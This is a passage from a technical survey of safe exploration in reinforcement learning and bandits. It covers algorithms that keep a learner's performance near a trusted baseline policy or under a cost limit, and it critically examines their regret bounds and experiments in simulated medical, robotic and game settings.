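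No theorem bounds the regret of either version or its probability of breaking the promise. The value networks also tend to overestimate, so Daoudi and colleagues had to make the ensemble check stricter than the actual tolerance. They set $\lambda$ to 5 for a simulated running robot and to 1 for a hopping one, because the hopping robot needed more exploration to learn. This is a reasonable way to get a working system, but the safety margin depended partly on how much exploration each robot needed.

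With bootstrapping, the learner stayed near the baseline's performance while learning to balance a pole on a cart, but the unconstrained learner fell far below the baseline early on. The ensemble version kept the two robots within a 20% tolerance most of the time. Each result is an average of three runs. Even three runs with no violations would be consistent, at the 95% level, with violations in up to 63% of runs, so these experiments can't replace the missing guarantee.

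In some of the robot experiments, caution seemed to speed up learning. Daoudi and colleagues attribute this to their baselines, which came from half-trained learners and already visited useful states. The tabular lower bound doesn't rule out such a benefit, because it assumes that playing the baseline provides no data.

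## How to stay near the baseline in every single episode

Suppose a hospital follows the pattern of run C, giving its first 200 patients standard care and the next 40 an experimental treatment. The cumulative promise holds throughout, but the surplus from patient 12 does not help patient 212, whose expected benefit is 60% lower than under standard care.

CUCB-VI concentrates its losses in this way by design, because it uses its savings for whole exploratory episodes. Li and colleagues object that an episode often matters by itself. A robot learning to walk, for example, should not damage itself on any walk, however well the earlier ones went. Requiring a minimum value in every episode meets this objection, but savings from earlier episodes can then no longer make up for a bad one, so the learner has to find room to explore within each episode.

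### Tossing a coin before each episode

One way to find that room is to toss a weighted coin before each episode, much like the earlier die roll that allowed exploration only on a six. That is the highest rate that the floor of 0.45 allows. If $p$ is the probability of exploring, the condition is

$$0.5\,(1-p) + 0.2\,p \;\ge\; 0.45$$

which holds as long as $p$ is at most 1/6. At that rate, 40 exploratory episodes take 240 episodes on average. Run C also explored in 40 of its first 240 episodes, so the expected regret is the same.

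The coin changes who bears the risk. In run C, patient 200 is certain to receive standard care and patient 201 is certain to receive the experimental treatment. With the coin, every patient has the same 1 in 6 chance of receiving the experimental treatment, and an expected benefit of 0.45 before the toss. After the toss, the expected benefit is 0.5 for a patient assigned standard care and 0.2 for one assigned the experimental treatment. The promise is therefore a fair description of the odds for someone deciding whether to enroll, but it doesn't protect the patient who is assigned the experimental treatment or limit how bad that treatment can be. A treatment worth −10 would still be permissible for one patient in 210.

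A real learner doesn't have the exact value of exploration, 0.2 here, so it has to use lower confidence bounds. If its only bound is that rewards can't be negative, it can explore with probability 10%. Conservative UCB starts at the same rate, with nine baseline rounds for each try of a new arm. If the learner also has only a lower bound of 0.47 for the baseline, the probability drops to about 4%. If that lower bound is below 0.45, the learner can only play the baseline and collect more data.

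EpsMix, the simpler of two algorithms by Li and colleagues, follows this rule. They acknowledge that the policy EpsMix draws for a given episode may fall below the floor.

### StepMix and the handover within an episode

Their main algorithm, StepMix, makes smaller departures from the baseline. Let $f$ be the floor and $\kappa = V^{\pi_b} - f$ the permitted shortfall per episode. The learner knows the baseline policy and the floor, but it doesn't need to know the baseline's value. Before each episode it does the following:

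1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all episodes so far, including baseline episodes.
2. It computes the optimistic policy. The uncertainty margins depend on how much the value of the next state varies, so they are narrow where it hardly matters which state comes next.
3. It builds $H+1$ candidate policies. Candidate $m$ follows the baseline for the first $m$ steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so candidate $H$ is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
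4. It computes a lower confidence bound $\underline{V}_m$ on the value of each candidate and finds the smallest $m$ for which this bound reaches the floor.
5. If that $m$ is 0, it runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate reaches the floor, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it mixes candidates $m$ and $m-1$, giving candidate $m-1$ the weight
$$\rho = \frac{\underline{V}_m - f}{\underline{V}_m - \underline{V}_{m-1}}$$

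Take episodes of three steps with a floor of 2.2, and suppose the lower bounds for candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 2.35, 2.30, 2.00 and 1.40. Candidate 2 is the last one whose lower bound is above the floor. The weight on candidate 1 is (2.30 − 2.20)/(2.30 − 2.00), or one third. The learner therefore follows the baseline at the first step, takes the optimistic action with probability 1/3 at the second, and follows the optimistic policy at the third.

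The mixture's true value is at least the floor $f$ because neighboring candidates differ at only one step, which makes that value a weighted average of the two candidates' true values. Each candidate's true value is at least its lower bound, and the weighted average of the lower bounds is exactly $f$.

With the same figures, EpsMix would run the full optimistic policy with about 16% probability and the baseline otherwise. StepMix departs from the baseline in every episode, but by less. Its guarantee still applies to the average over its own random choice. One patient in three would get candidate 1, which may be worth only 2.00.

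#### What the stricter promise costs

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, StepMix never breaks the promise and has a regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$$

up to logarithms. The first term is that of the best unconstrained algorithms, and the others don't grow with the number of episodes. The constraint stops mattering because a policy that follows the baseline for a while and then acts optimally is at least as good as the baseline. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every candidate clears the floor, including the fully optimistic one.

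The $1/\kappa^2$ comes from estimating the baseline's value, which StepMix is not given. It generally has to play the baseline until the error in that estimate is smaller than $\kappa$. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so this takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\kappa^2$, each of which adds $\Delta_0$ to the regret.

Li and colleagues are generous in describing the penalty as matching the known lower bound up to a constant. The lower bound, which comes from the weaker cumulative promise, has $\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)$ in place of $\kappa^2$. These differ by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which is 3 in the running example and 21 if the tolerance shrinks from 10% to 1%. It remains open whether the stricter promise requires a larger penalty or the analysis is loose.

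The experiments are small, with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Over ten trials in each setting, StepMix and EpsMix never fell below the performance floor, and both reached the optimal policy, EpsMix slightly sooner. An unconstrained algorithm fell below the floor in the early episodes. Raising the floor delayed learning, while a better baseline improved it. Li and colleagues also ran two earlier algorithms, DOPE and OptPess-LP, on an even smaller problem. DOPE left the baseline first but explored inefficiently and had much higher regret. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so it stayed safe but did not learn a better policy.

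#### When only the records of a safe policy exist

An operator may have logs from a safe policy but no usable description of it, for example when experienced staff made the decisions by judgment. StepMix can then start from a policy learned from the logs. The theorem allots half of the permitted shortfall to errors in the learned baseline and half to exploration. In the running example, $\kappa$ falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the effective baseline gap rises from 0.1 to 0.125, which makes the $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$ part of the penalty five times as large.

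The required number of logged episodes is of order $H^5SA/\bar\kappa^2$, where $\bar\kappa$ is the halved shortfall. In the experiments with logged data, the floor was 2.2 and no policy could earn more than 3, so $\bar\kappa$ was at most 0.4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives at least 38,000 logged episodes. The experiments used 5,000 and 8,000, and performance suffered little.

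### A limit on the actions a patient receives

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make a promise that no coin toss can satisfy. They judge each action in the situation where the learner takes it. Let $V_h(s)$ be the reward that the baseline would still collect from state $s$ at step $h$, and let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the reward if the learner first takes action $a$ and then returns to the baseline. With high probability, every episode must satisfy

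$$\sum_{h} \max\{V_h(s_h) - Q_h(s_h,a_h),\,0\} \;\le\; \eta$$

The left side is the episode's *reward deficit*, and $\eta$ is the exploration budget for each episode. Unused budget doesn't carry over to the next patient. Because of the maximum, a gain can't offset a loss within an episode either. If one action gains 0.3 and the next loses 0.06, the deficit is 0.06.

The algorithm also updates the baseline after every episode, using pessimistic estimates from all the data so far. Once a treatment has been shown to work, later patients are entitled to it or to one that is only slightly worse. With a fixed baseline, the learner could keep giving them the old standard of care.

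#### The override

The algorithm follows an optimistic policy from UCB-VI and keeps a running total of the estimated deficit, using a high estimate of $V$ and a low estimate of $Q$. When the total exceeds $\eta/2$, the algorithm switches to the baseline for the rest of the episode. With $\eta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.05. Two actions with estimated deficits of 0.02 each bring the total to 0.04, so the algorithm can still explore. If a third action adds 0.04, the total reaches 0.08 and exploration ends for that patient.

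The true deficit stays below $\eta$ only if no single action can lose more than $\eta/2$, which Xu and colleagues have to assume. In the running example, an exploratory episode consists of one bad choice that loses 0.3, so $\eta$ would have to be at least 0.6, more than the baseline's entire value. A promise about individual actions is therefore useful when harm builds up through many small steps, such as slightly wrong doses, but not when one action can do serious damage.

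#### Exploring the later parts of an episode

A learner that explores from the start of each episode until the override would use up this budget on the first few decisions for every patient and might never explore the later stages of treatment. Its regret could then grow in proportion to the number of patients.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by spreading one exploratory episode over several real ones. When an override occurs, the algorithm records the patient's condition. It gives the next patient baseline treatment until the same condition arises, then resumes exploring. Once the exploratory pieces add up to $H$ steps, the algorithm joins them into one *meta-episode*, which has the same statistical properties as a full episode of UCB-VI.

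This works only if the condition comes up again. The proof assumes that every policy reaches any state from any other within half an episode on average. That is hard to reconcile with a fatal disease, since a patient who dies can't return to an earlier state.

The regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes, and Xu and colleagues say their constraint increases it only by a negligible constant factor. By their formula, this factor is on the order of a million for the sepsis simulation below. It doesn't grow with the number of patients, but the theorem doesn't support calling it negligible, and the evidence that the constraint adds little regret comes from the experiments.

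#### Simulated sepsis and HIV patients

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Other researchers had built the simulation from intensive-care records. It has 750 patient states and 25 treatments, which combine five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Each patient's treatment lasts up to 20 steps, and each run had 50,000 patients. Xu and colleagues tested budgets between 0.078 and 0.119 and averaged at least four runs for each budget.

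The new algorithm kept within the budget for most patients. Unconstrained UCB-VI and the cumulative algorithm CUCB-VI exceeded it significantly more often, even when the budget was relatively large. This is expected of CUCB-VI, whose guarantee covers only the total over all patients. The new algorithm's regret flattened out at a similar rate to the other two, and came closer to theirs as the budget increased. The experimental result is weaker than the theorem, which guarantees that with high probability no patient exceeds the budget.

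The algorithms began with 500 randomly generated past episodes, which contained at most 10,000 treatment decisions. The simulation has 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, so the data behind the first baseline couldn't include all of them. Staying close to that baseline protects the first patients far less than staying close to the treatment that doctors already use.

The HIV simulation describes a patient by six continuous measurements, such as concentrations of cells and virus. Every five days, over 1,000 days, the learner chooses one of four drug combinations. Since a patient almost never returns to exactly the same measurements, the algorithm resumes exploring when the measurements are close enough to the earlier ones, and neural networks replace the tables. Xu and colleagues offer no proof for this version.

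| Method | Highest return in 1,000 episodes (millions) |
|---|---|
| Budget of 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Budget of 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Budget of 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning, which stays with the cautious baseline | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with random exploration | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The new algorithm had far fewer violations than Q-learning. Xu and colleagues also conclude that it improves on the purely cautious method, but the table hardly supports this. The version with a budget of 60 did worse than the cautious method, and most of the differences are within the margins of error, so careful exploration neither helped nor hurt much here.

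### When harm has its own scale

Requiring a minimum reward can't prevent harm that the reward doesn't measure. One remedy is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each action has a reward and a separate cost, and the expected cost of each episode must stay below a limit. For example, a delivery robot could earn reward for speed and incur cost for collisions. The known policy then serves as a safe fallback, though its reward may be poor.

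Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, start from an existing algorithm, S-OPS, that tosses a coin before each episode as EpsMix does. If the safe policy costs at most $\beta$, the limit is $\ell$, and the exploratory policy may cost as much as $w$, S-OPS plays the safe policy with probability

$$\frac{w-\ell}{w-\beta}$$

With cost defined as one minus reward, the running example has $w = 0.8$, $\ell = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.5$. These values give 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for exploration.

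A separate cost limit can be harder to satisfy than a reward floor. The best policy beats a reward floor by $\Delta_0+\kappa$, so small errors eventually stop mattering. The best policy under a cost limit may use up the whole limit, and then the learner must stay cautious as long as any uncertainty remains. The regret bound for S-OPS is of order $\sqrt{K}/d$, where $d$ is the safe policy's margin below the limit, so a smaller margin increases the entire bound.

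Zuo and Stradi reduce this cost by replacing the safe policy. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a much larger margin, obeying the limit in every episode of the search, and then uses that policy as its fallback. If $\rho$ now denotes the largest margin that any policy can achieve, the regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}$$

They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. With $d = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 10,000 episodes, and ignoring all other factors, the expression is 240, compared with 2,000 for S-OPS. For a reward floor, $d$ corresponds to $\kappa$ and $\rho$ to $\kappa+\Delta_0$, so the second term has the same form as the penalty for the cumulative promise.

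### SOOPER and the race car

These results are for problems with a limited number of states. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses robots with continuous movements. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *prior policy* that is safe but not especially good, which may come from a simulator or old data. SOOPER also learns a model of how the robot moves and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are for each state and action.

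Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

$$c_{\text{so far}} + \gamma^t\, \bar{Q}_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $d$ is now the cost limit. The first term is the cost already incurred in the episode. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the prior policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later costs less weight. If the check fails, the prior policy acts instead. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. It may take an action with a discounted estimate of 5, but an estimate of 7 triggers the fallback.

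The learner chooses its own policy by practicing in the learned model, with a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. A practice run ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 30, the learner prefers to keep control only if it expects to earn more than 30 without breaking the cost limit.

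SOOPER uses the baseline's value only in this way, to measure what giving up control is worth. It doesn't require the learner to earn at least that much reward. A robot could drive slowly and aimlessly for many episodes, earn far less reward than the prior policy, and still satisfy the safety guarantee.

#### The theorems and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Under the same assumptions, the total regret relative to the best safe policy after $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's motion. This bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of $N$, which requires very regular motion. Earlier methods for this kind of problem guaranteed a good policy only at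 the end and could perform arbitrarily badly before then.

The proofs assume that random disturbances are normally distributed, that the motion is smooth to a known degree, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are valid. The prior policy must also be at least as safe as the best policy from every state. This condition is demanding because exploration can take the robot to states that the prior policy would never have entered and where nobody has tested it. The theorems don't cover the practical version, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks.

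#### Benchmarks and hardware

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on slightly wrong physics, then let each algorithm continue learning under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and matched or beat every competing method that also stayed within it. It also did well in two harder tests, one with camera images as input and one with a prior policy trained only on two million recorded steps.

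They also trained a remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second, to reach a goal behind three tires. The prior policy came from a simulator and took a conservative route. In five repetitions, the car learned to earn roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is good evidence that the method can work on a real machine, although a small car driving among tires can make mistakes without doing much harm.

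### Lower baseline regret without a bound

An operator may accept a method without a guarantee if its losses are small in practice. *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret* (Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues, 2022) presents JIRL, a method in which the baseline and the learner share control. At every step, JIRL gets an action from the baseline. The learner acts only if its uncertainty about its own action is fairly low and its actions over the last few steps have stayed close to the baseline's. Checking several steps matters in driving, where a series of tiny steering differences can take a car off the road.

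When the baseline acts, the learner also trains on an invented experience in which its own action led to the same result but earned less reward. This teaches it to imitate the baseline. As it becomes more certain, it acts more often and can begin to improve on the behavior it has copied. Dey and colleagues give no bound on baseline regret and argue that none is possible without assumptions about the environment.

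They also measure baseline regret differently. At each step they count how much the baseline's reward exceeds the learner's, or zero if it doesn't, so their total is never negative. Even a perfect copy of the baseline can have positive regret under this measure. If both earn a click with probability 0.5, independently of each other, the copy's expected regret is 0.25 per step. The numbers are useful for comparing methods on the same task, but they aren't comparable with the baseline regret $B_K$.

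| Task | JIRL | Best of two standard methods that start by imitating the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 3,467 | 37,290 |
| Lunar lander | 2,863 | 60,744 |
| Two-legged walker | 16,814 | 33,039 |

The reduction compared with the same learning algorithm without JIRL ranged from a factor of 8 on the pendulum to 400 on a small self-driving car. The car's average lap time fell from 13.5 seconds under the baseline to 9.4 after 45 minutes of training. In a driving simulator, JIRL matched but didn't surpass the baseline, which had learned from an expert human driver.

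The walker had the smallest improvement. Almost 99% of its regret came after the learner had taken full control from the baseline. A stricter rule for handing over control would have reduced this regret considerably, but Dey and colleagues found that it also made learning much slower.

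## How to lose almost nothing to the baseline, and what that costs

A percentage tolerance lets the loss to the baseline grow with the length of the run, which some operators can't accept. The strictest requirement is for total baseline regret to stay below a constant, or grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Most papers on this requirement also let an adversary choose the rewards.

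In this section, $n$ is the number of rounds and $K$ is the number of actions, including any the baseline uses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The baseline is either one fixed action or a fixed probability distribution over actions. When an adversary chooses the rewards, actions have no fixed mean rewards, so regret to the best action compares the learner with the single action that turns out to have the highest total reward.

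### When the learner sees every result

An investor who holds one stock can still look up what all the others earned. This is *full feedback*. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) studies this setting, mainly with an equal split between all actions as the baseline. The learner can also split its stake, so its reward is a weighted average of the actions' rewards. Standard algorithms move weight towards actions that have done well. Their regret to the best action is of order $\sqrt{n}$, but they can lose just as much to the baseline.

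Suppose two actions alternate between rewards of 1 and 0 for 10,000 rounds, so that exactly one of them gives 1 in each round. Each action earns 5,000 in total, and so does an equal split between them. A standard learner raises an action's weight by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01, after that action gives 1. It starts with a weight of 0.50 on the first action when that action gives 1, but has only 0.49 on the second when the second gives 1. The learner therefore earns 0.01 less than the equal split every two rounds, or 50 less in total, even though switching to either action would have gained nothing.

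Smaller adjustments reduce this loss but make the learner slower to find a good action. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the product of the regret to the best action and the regret to the baseline is at least of order $n$ for any algorithm whose weights depend only on the difference between the actions' totals. Suppose such an algorithm takes $\rho$ rounds to raise an action's weight from one half to two thirds when that action always wins. It loses at least $\rho/3$ to the best action in that time. At least one of those rounds must raise the weight by $1/(6\rho)$ or more. An adversary can steer the totals to that point and then alternate the winner, so that the learner loses at least $1/(6\rho)$ to the baseline every two rounds. With $\rho = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the learner loses at least 33 to the best action on the first sequence and at least 8 to the baseline on the second.

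Other algorithms can do better, but there is a limit. If an algorithm's regret to the best action is of order $\sqrt{n}$, its worst-case baseline regret is also of order $\sqrt{n}$. Even if its regret to the best action is $\sqrt{n \log n}/10$, its baseline regret must grow at least as fast as $n^{0.02}$, up to a constant. This growth is very slow ($n^{0.02}$ is about 1.3 at a million rounds), but it means the baseline regret cannot stay constant. An algorithm with constant baseline regret must therefore have somewhat more than $\sqrt{n}$ regret to the best action.

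### Moving weight only on evidence

Phased Aggression, an algorithm by Even-Dar and colleagues, achieves constant regret to the baseline, but its regret to the best action grows by roughly a logarithmic factor. It runs an ordinary learner next to the baseline and plays a weighted mixture of the two. Let $R$ be a bound on the ordinary learner's regret to any fixed action, which is of order $\sqrt{n}$. With the thresholds in *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the ordinary learner starts with weight $1/R$. When the baseline has fallen more than $2R$ behind the best action, the algorithm doubles this weight, restarts the learner and begins a new phase.

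In phase $k$ the weight is $2^{k-1}/R$. The ordinary learner can fall at most $R$ behind the baseline, so the mixture can fall at most $2^{k-1}$ behind. This is 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. At the end of a phase, the baseline is more than $2R$ behind the best action and the ordinary learner is at most $R$ behind it. The ordinary learner is therefore at least $R$ ahead of the baseline, and the mixture has gained at least $2^{k-1}$. If the run stops in phase $k$, the total baseline regret is at most

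$$2^{k-1} - \left(1 + 2 + \cdots + 2^{k-2}\right) = 1$$

however long the run is. Each phase risks only what earlier phases have won, plus 1. When the two actions take turns, neither pulls ahead. With $R = 100$, the ordinary learner keeps its weight of 0.01, and the mixture loses about 0.5 instead of 50.

The drawback is a slow start. Suppose $R$ is 100 and the best action beats the baseline by 0.1 in every round. Each phase then takes 2,000 rounds, and the weight needs seven doublings to get from 1% to 100%, so the ordinary learner takes over only after 14,000 rounds. By then, even if the learner had picked the best action in every round, the mixture would have lost about 1,150 to that action, compared with 1,400 for the baseline alone. In the worst case, each phase adds about $2R$ to the regret and there are about $\log_2 R$ phases, so the total is of order $\sqrt{n}\log n$.

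### When the learner sees only its own result

A website that shows a visitor one page doesn't find out whether they would have clicked on another. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows that this makes small baseline regret far more expensive. He gives each arm $i$ its own figure $B_i$, the learner's largest possible regret to that arm in any problem where the arms' means differ by at most 1. Up to constant factors, a learner can achieve a set of figures below $n$ exactly when every arm satisfies

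$$B_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{n}{B_j}$$

If the baseline is one of the arms and the learner treats all the others alike, its regret to the baseline multiplied by its regret to each other arm is about $nK$. With $n = 10{,}000$ rounds and $K = 4$ arms, the product is 40,000. A learner that favors no arm can have a regret of about 200 to each. Lowering the baseline regret to 100 raises the regret to the other arms to 400, and lowering it to 10 raises theirs to about 4,000. At a baseline regret of 4, the regret to the other arms reaches 10,000, the most any learner can lose. Keeping the baseline regret constant as $n$ grows therefore makes the regret to every other arm proportional to $n$.

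As in the lower bound for the percentage promise, the learner has to use some of its allowance to gain information. Testing whether an arm is better or worse than the baseline by $\varepsilon$ loses about $1/\varepsilon$ in reward if the arm is worse. An allowance of 10 for three arms leaves 3.3 for each, which is enough to detect differences of about 0.3. If an arm is better by slightly less than that, the learner may never detect it and may forgo up to 3,000 in reward over the run. Conservative UCB avoids this loss only because its tolerance is a percentage, so its allowance grows with the run.

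These figures show how the regrets scale, but they aren't forecasts. With the constants in Lattimore's theorem, a baseline regret of 10 in a run of this length implies only that the regret to some other arm is at least about 30. The guarantee for the matching algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, is just as loose, since it allows 252 times the requested regret.

Unbalanced MOSS is an optimistic learner that adds the usual uncertainty bonus to each arm's average, then subtracts $B_i/n$ to penalize the arms it doesn't favor. With targets of 10 for the baseline and 4,000 for the others, it subtracts 0.001 from the baseline's score and 0.4 from every other arm's. The other arms also lose their bonus after six tries, while the baseline keeps one throughout the run. In a simulation with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, Unbalanced MOSS did better than the ordinary version when the best arm was one of the two it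 favored most, and worse when the best arm was one of the other eight. Lattimore calls his results "elegant, but disappointing".

### A baseline that already explores

The lower bound applies to a baseline that always plays the same action, so a learner that follows it learns nothing about the others. Müller and colleagues avoid this bound by requiring *coverage*, which means that the baseline plays every action with probability at least $\delta$. Following such a baseline adds no baseline regret and still produces data on every action. With $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 rounds of baseline play include about 500 tries of even the rarest action, enough to detect differences of roughly 0.045.

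Their algorithm is Phased Aggression with estimates in place of the results that the learner can't see. It works with losses, where a loss is one minus the reward. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws an action from the mixture of the baseline and an ordinary learner.
2. It divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that action, and sets the estimated loss of every other action to zero. If an action with probability 0.05 has a loss of 0.4, the estimate is 8. Since this happens in one round out of 20, the estimate is right on average.
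3. It adds up the estimates since the phase began. If the baseline's total exceeds the best action's by more than $2R$, it doubles the ordinary learner's weight and restarts it.
4. Otherwise it updates the ordinary learner, which moves weight away from actions with high estimated losses.

Coverage makes step 2 safe. While the baseline has at least half the weight, every action has probability at least $\delta/2$, so no estimate exceeds $2/\delta$. Without this limit, a single rare draw could produce a very large estimate and violate the bound $R$ that the accounting relies on.

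Müller and colleagues prove that, against any adversary, expected baseline regret is at most 1 and expected regret to every fixed action is at most of order $\sqrt{n}/\delta$, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that keeping baseline regret constant can make regret of order $\sqrt{n/\delta}$ unavoidable. For $\delta = 0.05$, the factor multiplying $\sqrt{n}$ is 20 in the upper bound and about 4.5 in the lower bound. If each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm closes this gap for long runs, up to logarithms.

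The proof uses very cautious settings. It sets $R$ to $\sqrt{2n\ln K}/\delta$, which is about 3,330 for four actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$. The first doubling then requires the best action to lead the baseline by 6,660, or an average of 0.67 per round over the whole run. If the true lead is 0.1 per round, the first doubling needs a run of at least 440,000 rounds, and the ordinary learner takes over completely only in runs of about 160 million rounds or more.

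Coverage can also cause a loss that the baseline regret doesn't include. Suppose Zonlex has always shown a page worth 0.5 and has three alternatives worth 0.4. To get 5% coverage, it must use as its baseline a lottery that shows the alternatives to 15% of visitors, 5% each, and this lottery is worth only 0.485. A learner with a baseline regret of 1 could then be 151 clicks behind the original page after 10,000 visitors. The theorem is more useful to an operator whose trusted policy is already random.

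### Never losing a fair game

Trusted strategies in games are often random, and Müller and colleagues designed their algorithm with games in mind. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a *min-max strategy* has the best possible worst case. If the game is fair, this strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move with probability 1/3, so $\delta$ is 1/3. But it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. An ordinary learner would soon win every round against that opponent, though it could lose an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$ to a clever one.

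With the min-max strategy as its baseline, the algorithm loses at most 1 in expectation to any opponent. If the opponent keeps playing a strategy that the algorithm can exploit, the algorithm's winnings grow in proportion to $n$. But an opponent who adapts may switch to better play once the algorithm starts winning, and then the second guarantee no longer applies.

Müller and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. The min-max strategy never makes certain moves, so they limited the algorithm to the moves that strategy does make, which gives a $\delta$ of 1/3. They repeated each experiment five times. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm didn't lose to the min-max strategy and won a significant amount from an ordinary learner. Against two opponents with fixed flaws, it earned about as much as the min-max strategy at first and then began to exploit them almost optimally.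 The ordinary learner eventually won at the same rate but lost money first. Against a third opponent, who played at random in one round out of five, the algorithm did only slightly better than the min-max strategy.

In games with several decisions, $\delta$ is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any sequence of its own moves. A baseline that chooses between two moves with equal probability at each of ten decisions has a $\delta$ of 1/1,024. Since the regret bound is proportional to $1/\delta$, coverage helps much less when episodes are long.

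### A budget that starts small

Phased Aggression needs $R$ in advance, so the operator has to know the length of the run and plan for the worst case, which wastes time if the environment is easy. COMPASS-Hedge, which requires full feedback, starts with a budget of 2 and doubles it only when the observed regret of Hedge, the ordinary learner inside it, exceeds the current budget. Each doubling starts a new *stage* with a low weight on Hedge, and within a stage the weight rises in phases as before. In the earlier example, where the best action leads by 0.1 per round, each phase takes about 320 rounds instead of 2,000 if Hedge's regret never exceeds 16. About 1,600 rounds after the budget reaches 16, Hedge takes over.

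*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* proves three bounds for this algorithm. The expected baseline regret is of order $\log^2 n$ in any environment. The regret to the best action is of order $\sqrt{n}\log^2 n$ against an adversary. It falls to order $\log^2 n/\Delta$ if the losses in different rounds are independent draws from one distribution and a single action is best, where $\Delta$ is that action's lead over the second best. The abstract describes the baseline regret as constant up to logarithmic factors, but these factors matter because $\log^2 n$ is about 85 at 10,000 rounds.

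The baseline can be any fixed strategy, because a learner with full feedback doesn't need coverage. The expected losses the adversary sets may depend on everything the learner has done, but the total effect of that history over any $m$ rounds must be at most of order $\sqrt{m}$.

The paper also tests COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. The algorithm stayed close to NVIDIA, the best single stock of the period, and to an index fund that served as the safe comparison. Two versions of Hedge fell well behind both. The result is encouraging but covers only one market history.

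### DUET and the need for coverage

DUET, the algorithm Hu and colleagues propose in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, aims for the same three guarantees without full feedback. It handles actions with several parts, such as a route through a network, where the learner observes the delay on each link it uses. The baseline has to cover every link, but not every route. If it uses links 1 and 2 half the time and links 2 and 3 otherwise, the learner can still estimate the delay on a route made up of links 1 and 3, which the baseline never takes.

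After every round, DUET adds up the estimated losses since the phase began and finds the action with the lowest total. It then runs two tests with a budget $R$:

1. If the ordinary learner's loss exceeds that total by more than $R$, DUET doubles $R$ and starts a new stage with a low weight on the learner.
2. Otherwise, if the baseline's loss exceeds that total by more than $4R$, DUET doubles the learner's weight and starts a new phase.

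If neither condition holds, the phase continues. The order of the tests matters because the weight rises only if the learner has stayed within its budget, so when it rises, the learner is more than $3R$ ahead of the baseline on the estimated losses. That gain covers what the learner might lose in the next phase. Each stage adds at most $2L$ to the baseline regret, where $L$ is the largest loss possible in one round, and the number of stages grows only with $\log n$.

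For an ordinary bandit with four actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem limits the expected baseline regret to 44, and doubling the length of the run raises that limit by only 2. The regret to the best action is of order $\sqrt{n/\delta}\,\log^3 n$ against an adversary that can react to the learner's probabilities but not to its current draw. With independent losses and a single best action, it is of order $\log^4 n/(\delta\Delta)$. DUET doesn't need the length of the run, the gap $\Delta$ or the type of environment as input.

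The logarithms make the adversarial bound useless for runs of ordinary length. Even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1, the bound for this example exceeds $n$, the most a learner can lose, until about 600 billion rounds. DUET may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The algorithm also has to list every action when it mixes the learner with the baseline, and a network with 20 two-way choices in a row has over a million routes.

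Hu and colleagues prove that they couldn't simply have dropped coverage. Suppose there are two actions and the baseline always plays the first, which has a loss of 1/2. The second has an average loss of either $1/2+\varepsilon$ or $1/2-\varepsilon$. A learner whose expected baseline regret never exceeds $B$ can try the second action at most $B/\varepsilon$ times on average when it is worse. With $\varepsilon = 1/(22B)$, that is $22B^2$ tries, too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. When the second action is in fact better, the learner therefore has a chance of at least 13% of playing the first in half the rounds or more. Its expected regret to the best action is then at least

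$$\frac{n}{330\,B}$$

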